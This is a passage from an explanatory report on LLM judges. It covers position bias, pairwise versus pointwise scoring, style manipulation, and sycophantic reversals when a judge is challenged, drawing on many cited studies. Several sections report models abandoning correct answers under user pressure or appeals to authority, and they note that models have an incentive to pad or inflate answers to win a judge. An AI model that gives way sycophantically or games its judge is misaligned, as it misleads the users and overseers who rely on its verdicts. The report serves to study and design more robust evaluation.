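| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.457 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 |

A judge with low bias can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.4-mini had the fifth-lowest bias of the 21 judges but agreed least with the experts, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest bias and the third-highest agreement. In the model, removing *b* leaves the judge's own preference, *d*, which may be wrong.

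Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models have less position bias than small, cheap ones, but there are large exceptions. For example, GPT-5.4 was far more biased than GPT-5.4-mini. They had predicted that three reasoning models would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. They switched off built-in reasoning in seven models, including these three, so the figures for those models may not apply when it is on.

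Many judges flipped more often on harder material. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini went from 12.7% to 38.0%. A constant bias would produce this pattern if the judges had weaker preferences on the harder questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, so a designer can't assume that a particular model will flip more on harder material.

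A result on one task also doesn't carry over reliably to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a moderate bias of 0.041 in this study, yet Cai and colleagues picked it as one of their five order-sensitive judges. It is safest to measure the bias on the material the judge will see.

Repeating the same prompt does not replace swapping the order of the answers, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge, was also the most consistent when it judged the same material again, with a reliability of 0.992.

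### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers can also try to remove the bias during training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method by Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) that rewards a judge for correct verdicts and for reaching the same verdict whichever claim comes first.

The second reward matters because consistency alone is easy to achieve. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never change its verdict after a swap. Training for consistency could replace a preference for one position with a preference for some irrelevant feature, and the swap test wouldn't detect it. A developer who trains a judge this way needs to test its flip rate, its accuracy on new questions, and its response to features such as length.

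Pointwise scoring, whether by a reward model or a prompted judge, avoids position bias altogether. Judging claims without comparing them may also have other benefits and drawbacks.

### Does comparison amplify irrelevant features?

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether tone and style influence a judge more when it compares answers than when it scores them. They used four open-weight models as judges, two small and two large. In the pairwise condition, they ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results, so position bias is unlikely to explain the differences. In the pointwise condition, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7.

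One experiment used chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering. They told that model to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. They then counted how often the rewritten answer won.

The other experiment used 400 tasks with formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers followed all the rules, but one had been rewritten in a different style, so the right verdict was a tie.

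| Judge | Rewritten answer wins, pairwise | Rewritten answer wins, pointwise | Equal answers tie, pairwise | Equal answers tie, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of pointwise ones. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

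High tie rates could mean that the pointwise judges couldn't tell answers apart, since flattery also wouldn't change the scores of a judge that gave everything a 7. Tripathi and colleagues checked this by comparing a good answer with one that broke one, two or three formatting rules. Both pairwise and pointwise judges usually identified the better answer, particularly when the other broke more rules. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially for answers that broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. So the pointwise scores reflected real faults, at least clear-cut ones.

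A model's developer could exploit this weakness. The researchers made the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated a leaderboard. The chatbots rose considerably in the pairwise rankings but moved much less in the score-based rankings.

### How far the result goes

The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of style. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites reversed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of pairwise preferences. Three such different features are unlikely to have almost exactly the same influence, so part of the effect may come from rewriting itself. Even a neutral paraphrase could change the verdict on a close pair or make a clumsy answer clearer. Ties also lower the pointwise figure, because a rewritten answer that only matches its rival's score doesn't count as a reversal.

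The experiment with equal answers has a different limitation. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RankJudge* that if one text is an edited copy of another, a judge can find the edit by comparing them, without assessing either text as a whole. They therefore generated the two conversations in each test pair separately. In the formatting experiment, style was the main difference between the two answers, so a side-by-side comparison drew attention to it. The MT-Bench experiment doesn't have this problem because its answers came from different models and so would differ in many other ways.

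Newer judges may also be less sensitive to length. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the pairwise verdict (at most 0.010 across all 21 models). They warn against generalising from a single prompt. Their test also used ordinary answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a writer deliberately pads an answer or makes it sound more confident to win. Models have an incentive to do this in debate and in training, where they benefit from producing whatever the judge favours.

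Nobody seems to have repeated the direct comparison of the two formats on the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, so the size of the advantage for pointwise scoring is uncertain. There is still reason to expect one, because a pairwise judge has to pick a winner or declare a tie, and a small difference in style can decide the result when two answers are equally good. A judge that scores from 1 to 7 will often give the same score to answers that differ slightly. This also hides small differences in quality, so the coarser scale is only an advantage if the small differences are mostly irrelevant.

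### Other costs of comparing

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen when each answer has a single score. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

When a judge sees more than two answers in one input, changing one can also change how it ranks the others. The same researchers had the judge rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the other two stayed in the same order. The larger model reversed its ranking of the other two 7.1% of the time when the replaced answer came last, and 13.5% of the time when it came first. A designer showing a judge three or more competing claims therefore has to consider how each claim affects the judge's reading of the others.

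The number of pairwise comparisons also grows faster than the number of answers. Scoring eight answers one at a time takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is shown in both orders.

The best model for comparing two conversations may not be the best for scoring each one. Tang and colleagues tested 21 models on pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance, where one conversation in each pair contained a deliberate flaw. They ranked the models by how well they compared the conversations, and again by how well they scored each one from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, which is strong but still allows individual models to rank differently on the two tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that comparing tests whether a model can tell two texts apart, while scoring tests whether it has a stable standard for quality.

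### When comparison helps people

Psychologists have found cases in which comparison improves human judgment. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one or $20 for the larger one, while people who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one.

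Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries, they can judge the number of entries by comparison.

Comparing options side by side can also reduce social bias. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, had participants act as employers choosing candidates for a maths or a verbal task. Those who considered one candidate at a time were influenced by the candidate's gender, while those who compared two relied on the candidates' past performance.

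These results seem to contradict those of Tripathi and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A judge can check whether an answer follows three formatting rules without seeing another answer, so comparison adds little information about the criterion and makes differences in tone more noticeable. A buyer needs a comparison to know what 10,000 entries are worth. This suggests that pointwise scoring suits criteria with a clear standard, such as whether code passes its tests, and that comparison suits qualities with no obvious scale, such as how thorough a summary is. The idea is plausible for AI judges, but the evidence comes from people, so a designer should test it before relying on it.

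Scoring each debater's argument alone would miss how the arguments bear on each other. If Alice argues that an averaging function is correct and Bob argues that it fails on an empty list, the judge needs both arguments to see whether Bob's example refutes Alice's claim. The designer can show the judge both and ask for the probability that the code is correct, rather than who argued better, so that the judge focuses on the code instead of the debaters.

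## Challenging a judge that has already answered

In the comparison introduced earlier, Kim and Khashabi found that most models adopted a conflicting answer more often when it came in a user's follow-up to their first answer than when they compared the two answers side by side. The effect on accuracy was much smaller and came almost entirely from two models.

### One counterargument, two settings

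Kim and Khashabi took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered them and explained their reasoning. When another model had answered a question differently, the researchers used its answer and reasoning to challenge the first model. If the first model was wrong, they took the challenge from a model that was right. This gave them about 3,600 disputes, and the first answer was right in roughly half.

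The table compares persuasion and correction rates in the two settings, with the challenger's full reasoning included in both. The persuasion rate is the share of disputes in which the model adopted the challenging answer. The correction rate is the persuasion rate when the first answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right.

| Model | Persuasion, follow-up | Persuasion, side by side | Correction, follow-up | Correction, side by side |
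|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 22.4 | 35.8 |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 21.1 | 24.6 |

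GPT-4o mini was the only model that accepted more challenges when shown the claims side by side than when shown them turn by turn. For DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, the difference in persuasion was not statistically significant.

Wrong challenges succeeded 45.2% of the time when made as a follow-up and 31.1% when the claims were shown side by side. Right challenges also succeeded more often as a follow-up, at 66.4% compared with 55.7%. The follow-up mainly made models more likely to accept a challenge, whether right or wrong (a change in criterion), and had much less effect on how well they told right from wrong (discrimination). Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout account for all of the average difference in correction rates between the two formats. The other six models averaged 22.6 points with a follow-up and 22.5 side by side.

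The first answer was right about half the time, so the extra mistakes and extra corrections nearly cancelled out. Final accuracy was about 61% after a follow-up and 62% side by side. A judge that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. If it were right in 80% of disputes at first and accepted right and wrong challenges at the average rates above, its final accuracy would be about 57% after follow-ups and 66% side by side, both lower than if it ignored the challenges.

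### Wording matters more than the setting

Kim and Khashabi also tried other ways of putting the same disagreement in a follow-up message.

| Challenge | Persuasion rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 56.1% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up, half the reasoning removed | 43.3% | 17.6 |
| Follow-up, answer only, formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 15.2 |
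| Follow-up, casual doubt and a different answer | 53.8% | 22.0 |
| Follow-up, casual remark on where the reasoning diverges | 48.6% | 20.8 |
| Follow-up, bare assertion that the answer should be different | 84.5% | 17.1 |

The formal answer-only message and the bare assertion both gave the model a different answer with no reasons, but their persuasion rates differed by 60 points. Only the formal message included a request to weigh the new answer against the model's earlier analysis. The model could have taken the assertion as an instruction or as a user supplying the answer key. The wording of a challenge can therefore change the persuasion rate by far more than the 12.5 points that separate the two settings.

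Removing half the reasoning brought the follow-up's persuasion rate down to the side-by-side level, but its correction rate was 7 points lower than side-by-side. So two arrangements can persuade a judge equally often and still differ in how much they help it. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise found on a separate benchmark that a model's willingness to update doesn't by itself make it selective about when to update.

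The models did respond to the quality of arguments. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 of the disputes on a 25-point scale. When the model changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning had scored 0.89 points higher on average than the original, and when it kept its answer, the original had scored 2.58 points higher. The correction rate also varied by subject. Across the six kinds of follow-up, it was 27 points on MMLU, a set of academic questions, and 10 on the common-sense questions.

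### What the comparison doesn't isolate

The two settings differ in timing, in who presents the challenge, and in where the model's own answer appears. The side-by-side prompt also leaves both answers unattributed and gives the model the role of evaluator.

The prompts also called for different kinds of response, and that difference alone could affect the results. The follow-up with full reasoning told the model to reply with only a letter, while the side-by-side prompt told it to analyse both lines of reasoning before concluding. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), small open-weight models answered a question, received a challenge and then wrote a reply of limited length before giving a final letter. The paper concludes that the length of the reply determines whether the challenge makes a model sycophantic, meaning it gives in to please the user, or helps it correct itself.

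The position of a formatting instruction can change how often a model gives in to a challenge. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved the instruction to answer with only a letter from the challenge to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often.

Kim and Khashabi may also not have controlled for reading order. They describe the side-by-side message as giving the question, the model's original answer and then the challenging answer. Their template has slots for a first and a second response, and they don't mention swapping the two or randomizing their order. If the original always came first, a preference for the first response would have favored it. Under the model of position bias from the previous section, a bias of 0.5 units of log-odds would be enough to lower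 the chance of accepting the challenge from 56% to 44%, which is the entire average gap. GPT-4o mini's exception could likewise come from a preference for the second response. Running the side-by-side condition in both orders would show whether reading order explains these results.

### The effect of having already answered

Gupta and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They were checking SycEval, an earlier benchmark that had reported more sycophancy when the user objected before the model answered than afterwards. But among SycEval's weaker objections, only the early version named a different answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that named the same answer as the early one.

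| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting before the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the model ended up with the user's answer. When both objections named an answer, two of the three models were more easily swayed after answering than before. Qwen3-4B was not, and on multiple-choice questions it showed the opposite effect. Having already answered can therefore make a model easier to sway, as Kim and Khashabi's result suggests, but it doesn't always do so. Both objections came from the user, so the experiment doesn't show how a neutral judge would treat the same disagreement.

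Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave each model the answer and stated accuracy of a supposed second model. In some runs the first model could see its own earlier answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see it and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't.

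Seeing its earlier answer raised the model's confidence even when the advice was blank, so it was treating that answer as evidence. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule implied, whereas supporting advice raised it by about the right amount.

In the hidden condition, the model could not see its own answer and received only the opposing one, with no arguments for either. A designer who starts a new conversation and gives the judge only the objection would create a similar imbalance.

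### Authorship against order

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any weight a model gives its own answer depends more on who wrote the text or on where the text appears. Three copies of a model answered a question independently, and each then read the others' responses along with its own. Where a peer disagreed, the researchers swapped the text in the slot labelled as the model's own opinion with the text in the peer's slot, without changing the wording. They separately moved the model's own slot from after the peers' responses to before them.

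| Model | Shift from labelling a text as the model's own | Shift from moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.749 | −0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.086 | +0.024 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.302 | −0.032 |

The shifts are measured in log-odds between the two competing answers. From even odds, the authorship label would raise the chance of choosing the text's answer to between 68% and 79%, while moving the text would change that chance by less than one percentage point. The authorship effect was 39 to 45 times as large as the position effect.

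The exact ratio means little because its denominator is close to zero. The position effect is also an average, so a preference for early text on some questions could have cancelled a preference for late text on others. The models were also participants revising their own answers, in a prompt that labelled every response. Judges comparing two unattributed answers do show position bias, as the previous section described. The result suggests that designers should hide authorship first and then check for order effects, since hiding authorship doesn't remove position bias.

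*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the same direction with stronger models. It challenged seven models with arguments for wrong answers. All seven abandoned correct answers more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by as much as 18.7. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were worse at telling good code from bad when the code appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh context, though merely stating who wrote it made little difference.

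These results make Kim and Khashabi's finding harder to explain. In their follow-up condition, the original answer was the model's own, which should have made the model more likely to keep it. When the answers were shown side by side, the original lost that advantage, yet the model chose it more often. If their models also favoured their own text, something in the follow-up condition must have outweighed that preference. Possible causes include deference to the user and the instruction to reply with only a letter.

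### Reopening a verdict

In the disputes so far, a model first answered a question itself. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested models as judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers and gave verdicts, and the researchers then reopened the comparisons in several ways.

| What followed the verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 1.0% |
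| A neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| A challenge favouring the answer the judge had rejected | 49% |
| A challenge favouring an answer chosen without regard to the verdict | 19.4% |

The first two rows would normally count as evidence that a judge is reliable, but the third shows that a perfectly repeatable judge can still change its verdict when challenged. Appeals to authority had the largest effect, reversing 74% of verdicts.

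In the last test, about half the challenges supported the verdict the judge had already given. If judges had simply followed the challenges, the answer each challenge favoured would have gained nearly 20 percentage points. Instead it lost 1.8 points compared with the neutral request, so judges must have left the favoured answer about as often as they moved to it. The published figures suggest that they dropped roughly 18% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported. The challenges seem to have made judges change their verdicts without moving them towards the favoured answer. The 18% is far below the 49% in the main test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

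Reversals made the verdicts worse overall. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals in the main test moved away from them. Random reversals would have done so 68% of the time, because 68% of the original verdicts had agreed with people. The judges were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing which verdicts to change. They reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with people and 45% of those that agreed, a difference of 9 percentage points.

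Stated confidence didn't identify which verdicts a challenge would reverse, since the judges always put it between 70 and 100 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was more useful, as challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where they had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. A pipeline that already runs two judges could use their disagreement to decide which cases a person should see.

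Both judges are now old models, and the test used only 100 pairs. Its main lesson for designers is that someone with an interest in the result should not be able to argue with the judge after the verdict unless the other side gets the same chance.

### Do newer models still give way?

No study seems to have repeated the full comparison between a follow-up and a side-by-side judgment on models released in 2026. Several studies have repeated parts of it and found very large differences between models.

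Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their results don't show how often a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong one. The share of correct answers that models abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1. The challenge presented the opposing argument without saying that anyone disagreed, so social pressure can't be the only reason models change their answers. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the models more likely to do so.

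Their results also qualify the idea that longer arguments persuade more. On average, models gave way 48.4% of the time to a one-sentence argument and 50.2% of the time to a ten-sentence one. With the longer argument, the two smaller Qwen models gave way about 10 percentage points more often, while GPT-5.1 and the other stable models gave way slightly less. Kim and Khashabi's shortest challenge included no reasoning, so adding one sentence of reasoning may have more effect than extending it to ten.

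*Certainty robustness* (2026) reports what happened when a user flatly told a model that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of 169. All three corrected the same number of wrong answers, 11, which is what one would expect if the weaker models' extra changes were mostly deference to the user.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user take opposite sides of contested topics in separate conversations with 13 assistants. They counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the user both times. The median assistant was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 78.9% when the user argued. In those arguments, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 7.9% of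 topics and Kimi K2 on 23.7%, so developers can evidently train models to resist this pressure.

Models' positions can be much more stable when other models challenge them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees that included GPT-5.6 models debated opinion questions, and members kept their original choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. This fits the idea that models defer to users in particular. But the committee members had to choose from fixed options, while Nogueira and colleagues had a judge model classify free conversation, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of who is speaking. Most of the committees' questions also had no correct answer, and a debate is useless if the judge never changes its answer or always does.

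### Putting the dispute to a fresh context

Kim and Khashabi recommend that a user who wants to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. For an AI judge, this means raising an objection in a context that doesn't contain the original verdict. The new judge should receive the question, the evidence and both positions in full, without being told which one the earlier judge chose. It should give its reasons before its answer, and the designer should run the comparison twice, once with each position first.

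The direct evidence for fresh contexts is encouraging but modest. Song (*Cross-Context Review*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
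|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | The work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole history and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the original session was not statistically significant. So a fresh context seems most useful in the situation considered here, when a model has already given a verdict and is asked to look again.

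A fresh copy of the same model may still share the first one's blind spots. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while the outside reviewer needed 2.3. If a model from another family is available, it is the better choice for judging the objection.

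Starting with a new judge also discards information. Suppose the programmer who asked for the averaging function said earlier in the conversation that lists may be empty. A new judge that sees only the code and the two arguments may dismiss Bob's objection as irrelevant. Song's fresh reviewer found 13% of the planted errors that depended on how the work would be used, while the first review in the original session found 18%, though Song didn't test this difference for significance. A fresh reviewer that also saw the original prompt found only 9%. The designer therefore needs to give the new judge the facts that bear on the dispute, and whoever selects those facts can influence the result.

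A fresh judge may also reject good objections. In Kim and Khashabi's data, judging side by side cut the acceptance of wrong challenges by 14 points and of right ones by 11. This helps overall when the original verdicts are usually right, but does harm when they are usually wrong.

The challenger should not be able to keep asking for new judges. If each judge accepts a wrong challenge 31% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a challenger who is wrong will persuade at least one of three judges 67% of the time. Allowing only one appeal, or letting the majority of a fixed panel decide, avoids this.

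When a designer can't open a new context, changing the model's perspective may help. Hong, Byun and colleagues, in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that having the model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in their debate scenario. Because sycophancy here means yielding to the user, a designer who tries this should also check that the model still accepts correct objections.

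## Feeding a judge evidence in pieces

Turn-by-turn presentation can change a verdict even when the judge hasn't already given one. Suppose the programmer's request, the averaging function, Alice's claim and Bob's reply arrive in four separate messages, and the judge is asked for a verdict only after the fourth. It has the same evidence as a judge that got everything in one input. But a chat model normally replies to every message, so when it decides, its input includes those replies as well as the evidence.

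### Polling a judge without leaving a trace

A researcher can track how a judge's belief develops by asking for it after each item of evidence. Asking within the same conversation could influence later beliefs, so the researcher can copy the conversation so far, ask the question in the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original conversation then continues without the question or answer in it. The recorded answers form a belief trajectory.

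How the judge is polled also affects the results. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, warns that models asked for a single probability tend to answer near 0% or 100%. If a judge has already answered 100%, its later answers can't show whether more supporting evidence has moved it. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead, extreme answers became less common in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in some set-ups the models' beliefs also moved less in response to evidence, by as much as 13.7 points. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used multiple-choice questions instead of asking for written numbers, and read off the probability the model gave to each option letter. They rotated the options so that a preference for one position would cancel out.

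A trajectory is easiest to assess when the Bayesian answer is known at every step. In the simplest BayesBench task, a model is given the results of 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, a Bayesian who has seen *n* heads in *t* flips puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*n* + 1) / (*t* + 2). After three heads in four flips, that is 67%, so a model that estimates 90% has overreacted. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

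Arguments about code or guilt don't have known probabilities. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had a model rate the strength of each piece of evidence in historical London trials and calculated Bayesian beliefs from those ratings. Larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones, and smaller models' beliefs correlated less. The reliability of this comparison depends on how accurate the ratings are.

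*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* checks a judge's updates against outcomes instead. If a judge doubles its odds after reading an item, the odds that the hypothesis is true should also double, on average. The experimenters estimated how much of each update the outcomes justified, where 1 means the updates were the right size. Every model scored below 1, from 0.13 for an untrained model to 0.89 for a version trained on the task. At 0.13, updates are about eight times too large. A designer could run the same check on a judge using cases whose outcomes are known.

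### One prompt or many

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of presenting material whole and in pieces. The researchers took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into small pieces. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. Separate pieces give his rate of 20 an hour, his target of 60 and the fact that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

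Fifteen models did the tasks in three conditions: with the original instruction, with all the pieces listed in one message, and with one piece per message and a free reply after each. With the list, their scores were 95.1% of those with the original instruction. With separate messages, their scores fell by 39% on average, even though they could make several attempts and each conversation ended as soon as one was correct. The list is the closest control for side-by-side presentation, and the high scores with it rule out the rewording of the instructions as the main cause of the drop.

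Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than with the original instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. If judging works the same way, a judge that receives a debate in pieces could give different verdicts on it from one run to the next.

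Newer models still have this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and measured a loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could retrieve documents.

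A judge may lose less than these models did, because it usually knows the question from the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants because they assume a vague opening request means what a typical user would mean by it, and the simulated users in these experiments never correct them. A judge told to decide whether a function handles every list has less to guess. But misread intent can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues say the conversation lacks the information needed to settle the user's intent, yet models given the same pieces in a single list did nearly as well as they did with the original instruction.

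### What the model wrote in between

A model that receives evidence in pieces may answer differently partly because of its own earlier replies. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this self-anchored drift in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. They describe a model making assumptions while it has only part of the information, then relying on them in its final answer after the rest has arrived. When they replaced a small model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, its predictions moved closer to those it made from the complete instruction.

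Li and colleagues tested whether this improves the final answers. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations, replacing every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions. However, the user's messages came from the original conversations, and some may have made less sense without the replies.

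The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software tools and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On tasks with a right answer, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures, though some of these results would probably have changed on any rerun. The improvement didn't come from shortening the conversations. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original reply worked as well as saying it once.

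Early replies may contain both premature guesses and useful work. In a coding task, an earlier draft may be worth keeping. For a judge, an early note that the function divides by the length of the list could help later, while an early verdict that the code is correct could do harm. The experiment removed both kinds of text together, so it can't confirm this.

### Offering the options one at a time

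The "stick-or-switch" test makes the model choose an answer at every turn. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, ran it on medical multiple-choice questions. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, each later message offered another wrong answer and asked it to stick or switch. Switching even once counted as failure.

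In a second version, the model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the next message offered either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows results for MedQA, a set of questions based on US medical licensing exams.

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct to the end, one at a time | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer |
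|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

The average drop of 16.4 points depends heavily on three models, and without them it is 7.5 points. These are the Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which all finished at about 6%, while the 4-billion version finished at 57.2%. Such similar scores at three sizes suggest that the models share a tendency in how they answer the "stick or switch" question, rather than each judging poorly.

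Chance could explain some of the remaining drop. If a judge had a stable ranking of the options, it would choose the right answer in every comparison whenever it ranked that answer first, so splitting the options would not lower its accuracy. But a judge with an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly each time would get three comparisons in a row right only 73% of the time. Guo and colleagues used settings that allow random variation, so their result combines this inconsistency with any effect of the conversation.

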